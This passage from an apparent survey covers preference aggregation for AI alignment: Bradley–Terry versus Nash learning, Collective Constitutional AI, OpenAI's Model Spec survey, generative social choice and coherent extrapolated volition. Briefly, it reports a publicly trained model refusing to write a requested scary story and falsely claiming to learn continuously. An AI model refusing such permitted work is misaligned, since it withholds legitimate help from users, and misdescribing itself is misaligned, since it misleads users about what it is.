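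Pairwise comparisons don't carry enough information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose one response mentions a grant. A fifth of people value it at 1 and every other response at 0, and the rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. If choices follow a logistic curve with $\eta = 5$, the grant response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a tiny change in the size of the groups makes it exactly half. The other responses tie with each other too, because each person values them equally. With the adjusted groups, a developer with one comparison from each of a billion people couldn't tell which response has the highest average value, though the grant response averages 0.2 and the others 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic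 curve flattens out.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per annotator and many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion better than

$$\frac{\eta}{4\sigma(\eta) - 2},$$

which is about 1.1 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5 for $\eta = 10$. For sharp choices this is roughly $\eta/2$. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. For standard reward learning without a KL penalty, the worst case grows at least in proportion to $\eta$, about twice as fast, and is never more than the square of the formula above.

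The proof for Nash learning is short. Straight lines above and below the logistic curve show that for any two responses,

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,W(y').$$

Averaging gives the same inequality for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average value, so the left-hand side is at least zero when those two are compared. Rearranging gives the bound. The argument for the Borda count uses the inequality twice, which produces the square.

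The gap widens when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. Nearly everyone loves *c*, likes *a* a little and sees no value in *b*, while a tiny minority values only *b*. Most comparisons in the data involve *c*, so the scores of *a* and *b* depend on how often each one beats *c*, and the minority's votes give *b* a slightly higher score than *a*. If the starting model almost never writes *c*, training is in effect a choice between *a* and *b*, and the result is *b*. In such cases the distortion of standard reward learning grows exponentially with $\eta$, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

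That example requires comparison data very different from what the starting model writes. Developers often have annotators compare the model's own responses instead, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the exponential problem can get when they do. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so researchers have not settled how the two methods compare. A better worst case also doesn't guarantee a better result every time. In the mild-majority case above, Nash learning would pick A, even though B, the Borda count's choice, is worth nearly twice as much.

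Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so the same bounds apply to it. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. For some ways of choosing which models to pair, this loss has no limit, and they find it worrying that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

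All of this assumes that everyone's values lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone is equally consistent in choosing what they prefer. Someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully would therefore look like someone with strong preferences.

### Two questions instead of one

Asking each annotator a second question recovers some of the information that single comparisons miss. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between blunt and gentle answers, while in another, half the people always want blunt answers and half always want gentle ones. With one comparison per person, both populations split 50 to 50. If everyone is asked twice, with fresh examples of blunt and gentle answers, the indifferent people give matching replies half the time, while people in the divided population always do. If $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ picks the blunt answer, single comparisons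 reveal only the average of $p_i$, while pairs of comparisons also reveal the average of $p_i^2$, and hence how much people differ.

In the grant example, suppose each person compares the grant response with two others. About 31% will choose it both times, compared with 25% if everyone tossed a coin, so it can be distinguished from the other responses. Two comparisons aren't enough to tell whether a minority loves the response or hates it, because the figure is 31% in either case. A third comparison is enough, because about 24% choose the response all three times if a fifth of people love it, and 19% if a fifth hate it.

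Halpern and colleagues report that when everyone's values are weighted sums of known features, two comparisons can be enough, under mild conditions, to determine the whole distribution of preferences in the population. A developer can then optimize any welfare objective. Halpern and colleagues also mention studies that use the time an annotator takes to decide as a sign of how strongly the annotator feels.

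Collecting the second answer is not enough if the rule ignores it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound holds for any number of comparisons per person if the rule never favors a response that loses every majority contest. If the minority in the grant example were slightly smaller, the grant response would narrowly lose all of its contests. A rule that still picked it, because it would do the most good, would have to overrule a majority in every contest. Developers also have to record which answers came from the same person, information that the Bradley–Terry loss does not use.

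### Protecting the people who do worst

Once strengths are known, they can be combined in ways other than adding them up. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values, ranks the even response higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. (Nash welfare and Nash learning are both named after John Nash but are otherwise unrelated.) The max-min objective compares only the values for whoever is worst off, so it also ranks the even response higher, by 2 to 1.

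Because a language model can mix responses, these objectives can lead to different compromises. In the strong-majority case, they produce the following mixtures of A and B.

| Objective | Share of A | Share of B | Value to each of the 51 | Value to each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Nash welfare | 64% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Max-min | 10% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

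Max-min makes the two groups equal by taking 0.72 from each member of the majority to give 0.18 to each member of the minority. Many people would consider that loss too large for the gain. Max-min also lets whoever reports the lowest values determine the outcome, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies max-min to groups of annotators, so a single unusual person has less influence.

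A practical advantage of Nash welfare is that nobody has to decide how one person's unit of value compares with another's, because doubling one person's values doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it needs a zero point for each person, and moving that point can change the result. In bargaining, where the idea comes from, zero is what people get if they fail to agree. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, although one candidate is the value each person places on the starting model's answer.

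### Measuring the losses on real preferences

*Algorithmic Impact* puts several of these objectives into one framework. Each person $n$ again values options by a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta_n$. For each choice $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two options' features, and let $t_z$ be the model's probability of picking the first option, minus one half. The model's impact is the vector

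$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[t_z\,\alpha_z\big],$$

and person $n$'s average gain compared with random choice is the weighted sum $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, however different their parameters are. Finding the model with the highest average gain becomes a linear problem, and it stays linear if the designer adds a floor, $\theta_n^{\top}\psi \ge b_n$, below which no one's gain may fall. The solution with floors still maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for the people whom the floor protects. Max-min corresponds to the highest floor that everyone can share. These extra weights depend on what everybody else wants, so a designer can't fix them before collecting the preferences.

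For the paper's four sets of real choices, the table shows how far average welfare under random dictatorship falls below the highest achievable average. Random dictatorship lets a randomly drawn participant make each choice. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

| Domain | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted |
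|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where majorities are larger. In the kidney data, participants mostly agreed on which features should count in a patient's favor but differed over how much.

In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, even the model with the highest average gain left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. A floor removed those losses but lowered the average gain, mostly because including a small number of annotators reduced the gains of everyone else.

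These are among the few measurements of welfare on real preferences, but the fitted weights again don't separate how consistently people chose from how much they cared. The food data come from only 19 people. The model for the trolley problems predicts 60% of choices, where guessing would get 50%, so it is a weak basis for estimating how much welfare anyone lost.

### People who disagree about facts

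Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same known probabilities for each gamble, but real annotators disagree about what is true as well as about values. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that this disagreement undermines the theorem. If people differ in both their values and their probabilities, a collective ranking generally cannot be based on a single set of probabilities and a single utility function and also match every unanimous preference, unless it is one person's ranking.

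Suppose two people share an assistant that has one day to spend on their projects. One of them is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and the other is 90% sure that it won't. Rain doesn't change what the day is worth to either of them. One plan gives the whole day to the first person if it rains and to the second if it doesn't. Each expects to get 0.9 of a day from this plan, so both prefer it to an even split. But suppose the assistant compares plans using its own estimate of the chance of rain and a fixed weight for each person. If one person has more weight, the best plan gives that person the day whatever the weather. If the weights are equal, all plans that use the whole day tie, including the reverse of the plan above, from which each person expects only 0.1 of a day. So no choice of fixed weights and a single forecast makes the plan they both want better than all the others.

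Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out in 2018 what an assistant has to do instead. To leave no improvement that both people would accept in advance, it must let the weights change as evidence arrives. After it observes evidence $e$, person $i$'s weight becomes proportional to

$$w_i\,P_i(e),$$

the original weight times the probability that person $i$ had given to that evidence. If it rains, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the first person gets the day. In effect the two have made a bet, and both accept it because each expects to win.

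The drawback is that people who predict badly lose influence over everything, including matters of taste. An annotator with mistaken beliefs about vaccines would have less say over whether medical answers should be blunt or gentle.

One can also question whether such agreements deserve respect. Suppose one annotator wants the government to have more revenue and believes a certain tax would raise it. Another wants it to have less and believes the same tax would lower it. Both prefer the response that recommends the tax, and one of them must be wrong about its effect. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that a collective decision need not follow it. On that view, a developer should settle the factual question with the best evidence and combine only the values. A pairwise comparison makes this difficult, because both annotators submit the same vote and neither has to give a reason.

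## Public votes on written principles

Some developers have collected votes on written principles, such as "The AI should tell the truth", and trained a model on the principles that won. But somebody has to edit the voters' proposals, and a model has to apply the result. Either step can change what the voters get.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe the resulting language model is the first to be fine-tuned on principles the public chose together.

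A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It accepted only people who had read about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because participants in pilots without this filter had written confused and off-topic statements. The sample therefore probably followed AI more closely than most Americans. The team assumed that the filter wouldn't add much bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of ChatGPT is much easier than passing the filter.

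They voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people respond to each other's short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, a participant could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Both published accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

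To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated rates of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This is the formula for Nash welfare, applied to groups instead of individuals. Here the algorithm found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the team removed invalid participants. Suppose one statement is supported by everyone in the larger group and 65% of the smaller one, and another is supported by 86% of each group. The first has slightly more supporters overall, 88% against 86%, but scores lower, at 0.65 against 0.74.

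The team chose the cutoff to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas, to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail. The resulting cutoff was 0.723. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements were included. The excluded statements included one that ranked the common good above individual rights and an opposing one that put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare.

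Three people then merged similar statements by hand, for example reducing ten about bias and objectivity to four. Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

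Merging similar statements changes how much an idea counts in training. A grader model judges each pair of responses by a principle, and the team gave all principles equal weight, so keeping all ten statements about objectivity would have counted that idea ten times instead of four. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier post about the project, acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

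Nine of the 21 seed statements appear almost word for word among the 75 principles, including those against torture and threatening behavior. The human rights principle that Anthropic uses to illustrate the overlap between the two constitutions was also a seed statement. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them. Participants approved these statements and might have proposed similar ones unprompted, but some of the overlap reflects the researchers' choice of seeds.

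### How the public's model compared

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, then compared them on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and human raters' choices. Elo scores summarize the raters' choices, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
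| GSM8K, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the harmlessness gap is statistically significant, and only barely. Anthropic's post reported no significant difference, and the paper in one place calls this measure "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. Since there was only one model per constitution, chance differences in training could have contributed to any of these gaps.

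On political survey questions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. A model can follow people's wishes about how an AI should behave without sharing their opinions, as this one apparently did by keeping out of politics.

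### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, from judgments about particular responses to general principles. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they did not have to read the Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking.

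OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

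OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher drafted proposals after reading participants' rankings and reasons, and a model judged whether the written reasons supported them. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more people.

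Staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, including clarifications of ambiguous wording, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI was least willing to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy of instructions. It said that participants judged individual responses without considering wider effects. For instance, they could judge a piece of political writing without thinking about targeted persuasion on a mass scale, or erotica without thinking about children's safety. These concerns are legitimate, but they allowed staff to overrule participants on some of the subjects where the two groups disagreed most. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

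OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in October 2026, organizing it around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. It is unclear whether public input influenced the revision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had said the company was investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment", but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

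### Statements that represent every large group

Both projects looked for views that most people share. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents each group in a divided public in proportion to its size. The model predicts how highly each person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written, and drafts new statements that a given group would rate highly.

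Suppose $n$ people are to be represented by $k$ statements. The method matches each statement to an equal share of the people, rounding where necessary. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement matched to that person. The list satisfies balanced justified representation if there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\vartheta$ for which

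$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \vartheta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \vartheta \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and some possible statement would suit every member to a certain degree, at least one member must get a statement that suits them that well.

The method builds the list one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, the model first drafts a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The method matches the 20 people who rate it highest to that statement, removes them from the pool, and repeats the process with the other 80.

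To prove this by contradiction, suppose a group of at least 20 people violated the guarantee, and consider the first round in which any of its members left the pool. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so at least 20 people would have rated $\alpha$ at $\vartheta$ or higher. The statement the method chose must have done at least as well, so everyone matched to it, including the departing member, rated it at $\vartheta$ or higher. This contradicts the assumption that the group violated the guarantee.

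The guarantee is weaker than "every large group is represented" might suggest. In a group of exactly 20, 19 people can still get statements that suit them badly. Larger groups are better protected. If 60 people would all be happy with the same statement, at most 19 of them can fall below the threshold, because the guarantee rules out 20 of them doing so.

The guarantee also assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and finds the best of all possible statements. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows for errors. If predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ and drafted statements fall short of the best rating by at most $\delta$, the threshold in the guarantee loosens by $2\beta + \delta$. With other drafting errors, a group must be larger before the guarantee protects it.

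Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements and surveyed another 100 people. They matched the new participants to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't test the guarantee itself, which covers every statement anyone could write.

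A representative list of statements describes a disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A developer with five conflicting statements about abortion would still need a rule for training one model on them, or would have to train several models. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

### Decisions that no vote settled

The table lists the decisions in these processes that staff or a model made without a vote.

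| Stage | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | Abortion pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Staff chose the US public and screened for familiarity with AI | Staff set the entry criteria, including reading English | Staff chose US residents |
| Questions | Staff chose the platform and wrote the instructions and seed statements | Staff chose the prompts, and models wrote the responses | Staff chose the topic and the number of statements |
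| Interpretation of opinions | Staff removed or reworded statements | A model decided how the Spec ranked each set of responses | A model predicted people's ratings |
| Combination | Software formed the groups, and staff chose the score and cutoff | Staff and a model looked for patterns in disagreements | Staff chose the guarantee |
| Wording | Staff split, merged and reworded statements | A researcher and a model drafted changes | A model drafted the statements |
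| Final approval | Staff settled the text | Internal reviewers accepted or declined changes | No decision, but a new sample rated the statements |
| Training | Staff chose the prompts and the weights, and a model applied the principles | Staff train models on the Spec | None |

Some of the least visible decisions came during training. Early versions of the Collective Constitutional AI models answered "hey" by apologizing for previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and Anthropic reports that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected. The team also used the same prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

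Many of these decisions were reasonable, and some were unavoidable because staff couldn't have trained a model on 1,127 unedited statements. But a vote could have settled others, such as whether the merged text still meant what people had agreed to.

### Dissenters and conflicting principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority", since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring formula partly answers this objection. With two groups, a statement could pass the cutoff only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it, so the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. But this protects only minorities that the software recognizes as groups. A statement that 5% of people strongly oppose would still pass, with a score of about 0.90, if those people were spread evenly across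 both groups and everyone else agreed with it.

Huang and colleagues reply that there was little disagreement. For the median statement, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people can accept principles they disagree with if they were chosen through a fair procedure, and note that every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote.

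Participants may agree less than their votes suggest. The public constitution favors responses that have "the most good qualities" or are "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". People with different values can easily endorse such phrases because each can interpret them differently. Selecting for consensus favors vague principles, which the grader model then has to interpret. Participants also never voted on the finished constitution, and agreement on separate statements doesn't imply agreement on the whole. If each participant had a 90% chance of agreeing with each of the 75 principles, independently of the others, fewer than one in 2,000 would agree with all of them.

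The chosen principles can also conflict. The model trained on the public constitution refused to write a very scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The public constitution favors the "least scary" response, but it also favors the most creative and the most helpful, and no vote decided which should take priority. In another test, the public's model said it was continuously learning from new data. Its constitution favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", but also the most truthful one. The rewording seems partly responsible, because it turned a wish about how an AI should behave into a preference for responses that claim it behaves that way.

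Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They suggest arranging principles in a hierarchy, giving participants time to deliberate and asking them to judge particular cases. Cases would help pin down vague words, but OpenAI reports that participants in its survey judged cases and still didn't weigh one principle against another. To settle a conflict between principles by vote, a developer has to ask voters about it directly, for instance by asking whether a model should write a frightening story when a user requests one.

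*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a more ambitious form of public participation, in which citizens would draft a constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations. Developers would be required, or given strong incentives, to use it in training every frontier model in the jurisdiction. Abiri argues that a company's constitution makes the company's principles visible but lacks political authority, because the company alone chooses them. Abiri also proposes AI courts, which could take over some of the decisions that now fall to a grader model, since courts regularly decide between conflicting legal principles and give reasons.

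The proposal assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers say. *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field and found that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. A binding constitution would also be harder for dissenters to avoid. People who dislike one company's principles can now switch to another company's model, but switching would not help if every frontier model had to follow the same principles.

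## Coherent extrapolated volition as a target

Every aggregator described so far starts from choices people actually made when comparing responses or voting on principles. Some of those choices rest on mistakes that people would not make if they knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a different target, CEV, which is roughly what people would want, where they would agree, if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI far more intelligent than any human, whose builders might get only one chance to give it the right goal.

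### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is to have box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

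Fred would need to learn only one fact to ask for B instead. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have given up many of his present beliefs. Extrapolating his volition means using a detailed model of his current mind to predict what he would want after those changes.

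The full definition has eight clauses.

| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct the person's factual mistakes, as with the diamond |
| "thought faster" | Allow more time and ability to reason, so that someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds the simple one |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Discount motives that the person would like to be rid of |
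| "had grown up farther together" | Predict how people would influence each other, instead of developing each one in isolation |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where the outcome depends on choices that people haven't made yet |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Act on wishes that reinforce each other across people |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Use only the desires that the person would want the procedure to use |
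| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself |

The third clause can overturn what a person sincerely says. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that the idea would horrify him if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. A procedure limited to Fred's words and choices could not have reached this conclusion.

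Three quantities indicate how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would turn the banana down if offered it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. A decision the person actually makes has a distance of zero. At a short distance they would readily agree with the volition, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and gave no formula for any of them.

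### How agreement counts

Combining billions of volitions into one target requires a voting rule, which Yudkowsky only outlines. Coherence, his measure of agreement, rises as more people actively agree and as their views become stronger or more settled. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

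If a group's influence were its size multiplied by how strongly its members cared, the 10% would win by caring more than six times as much. On that reading, CEV would have the college chatbot mention the Pell Grant, because the students who need it care so much more than the other users. But neither CEV nor Harsanyi's theorem settles how to compare strength of feeling between people. It is also unclear how to weigh a calm, settled conviction against a furious one.

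Coherent extrapolated volition requires less agreement to stop something than to steer towards it. Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The rule is therefore not neutral in the social choice sense of treating all options alike, because it favors leaving things alone. That makes sense for an AI that could rearrange the planet, but it is less helpful for a chatbot, where refusing to answer a medical question could count either as holding back or as doing harm.

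Where wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave people to their own choices. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on the proposal, Yudkowsky gives the example that nearly everyone would want protection from a murderous AI, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should provide the protection and let each person choose their toppings. CEV therefore drops one condition of Arrow's theorem, that the result is always a ranking. If the volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that everyone can see the attempt has failed. An ordinary reward model has no such mechanism, however much its annotators disagreed.

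In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought a halt was the likely outcome and pointed out that it would not stop other groups from building a superintelligence with a different goal.

Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky changed his mind about their place in the proposal, and he left both views in the essay. He now saw CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what people would want to replace it with. If the starting procedure requires compromise, people have to compromise even on how to get rid of compromise. So he made the rules about strength and stopping optional, and suggested that a strong enough win might rewrite the whole procedure. This leaves the aggregator without a fixed voting rule, so nobody can say what it would do with a given set of volitions.

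His later qualifications go further. In the Arbital entry, he recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal. He thinks a first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks instead, and its builders could agree in advance to use CEV for a second one. An AI pursuing CEV would act on its own, with no defined end to its task, which makes it harder to keep safe. Its builders would also need to teach it what phrases like "know more" mean before it could start. The entry's summary of CEV leaves out the clause about growing up together, which Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, had called especially vulnerable. In 2023 Yudkowsky added that trying to implement CEV probably wasn't a good move for people of ordinary human intelligence, however long they deliberated.

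### What a click leaves out

An annotator's click on the better of two responses records a decision. To train on volitions instead, a developer would need to know what the annotator would have clicked after learning more.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post about the proposal, Yudkowsky describes how one might extrapolate what a person wants when they are about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of the person predicts that they will drink it. One then separates the model into the person's values and beliefs, replaces the beliefs with better ones, and runs it again. The modeled person values water and now knows that the glass contains bleach, so the model predicts that they will want something else.

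In symbols, let $P_i(s)$ be the probability that annotator $i$ gives to a state of the world $s$, and $u_i(y,s)$ the value of response $y$ to that annotator if $s$ is true. The click depends on the first of these sums, and the better-informed preference on the second, where $P$ stands for the best available estimate:

$$\sum_s P_i(s)\,u_i(y,s) \qquad\qquad \sum_s P(s)\,u_i(y,s)$$

Comparisons are evidence about the first sum only. Suppose one response recommends a supplement and another recommends seeing a doctor. Both of the annotators below value the second response at 0.5. They each think the supplement has an 80% chance of working, but the evidence supports a 10% chance.

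| | Value of the supplement answer if it works | Value if it doesn't | Average, own beliefs | Average, best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second annotator, who likes to manage without doctors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both people click on the supplement by the same margin, but only one would switch with better information. A developer could not work out which one from any number of further clicks on this pair of options.

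A developer could correct annotators' beliefs before the vote by having them read the evidence or debate the question with each other. Each ballot would still come from a real person, who can say whether they stand by it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that someone helping a friend in everyday life should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view is final. However, someone has to choose the evidence, and annotators can't read up on every subject that comes up in conversation with a chatbot. A few hours of reading also does little to change the motives a person would like to be rid of.

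Alternatively, a language model could simulate the reflection by predicting what each annotator would choose after learning more. Models already predict how people will rate statements, as in Fish and colleagues' abortion pilot. A developer could test the simulation by briefing a sample of annotators and comparing their new choices with the predictions. But Yudkowsky wants to approximate what people would think after a year of reflection, or after fifty years of growing up, and a test of those predictions would take too long to be useful. The more reflection the model simulates, the harder it is to tell whether its output predicts the annotator's view or reflects the model's own leanings, which earlier training on people's clicks has already shaped.

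Muehlhauser and Helm would look for volitions in inconsistent choices. They suggest that the brain has several systems for valuing things, and that people would endorse only the deliberate one on reflection. Habits, which repeat whatever worked before, would then bias choices in a predictable direction, whereas the Bradley–Terry model in effect treats inconsistency as random noise. If researchers could tell when habit had driven a choice, they could correct for this bias, which averaging over more annotators cannot do. This is a hypothesis about brains, and applying it to annotators would take much more than click data.

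All of these approaches start from a preference, but evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that sometimes there isn't one. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and rated a reworded request for much the same thing 0. The team found three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. When the same annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

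Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to annotation in general. They expect many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one to reflect stable preferences.

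CEV would give a non-attitude little weight because it is nearly all spread, in Yudkowsky's terms, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss gives it as much weight as a firm conviction. Constructed preferences are harder for CEV to handle, because if a judgment depends on which consideration comes to mind first, the outcome of a year's reflection may depend on it too.

### The order of reflection

In a discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that people who dislike beer often come to enjoy it if they persist. Those who persist are glad they did, and those who give up miss nothing. Both outcomes survive reflection, and which one a person reaches depends on their history. The commenter suspects that good and evil may be acquired tastes as well.

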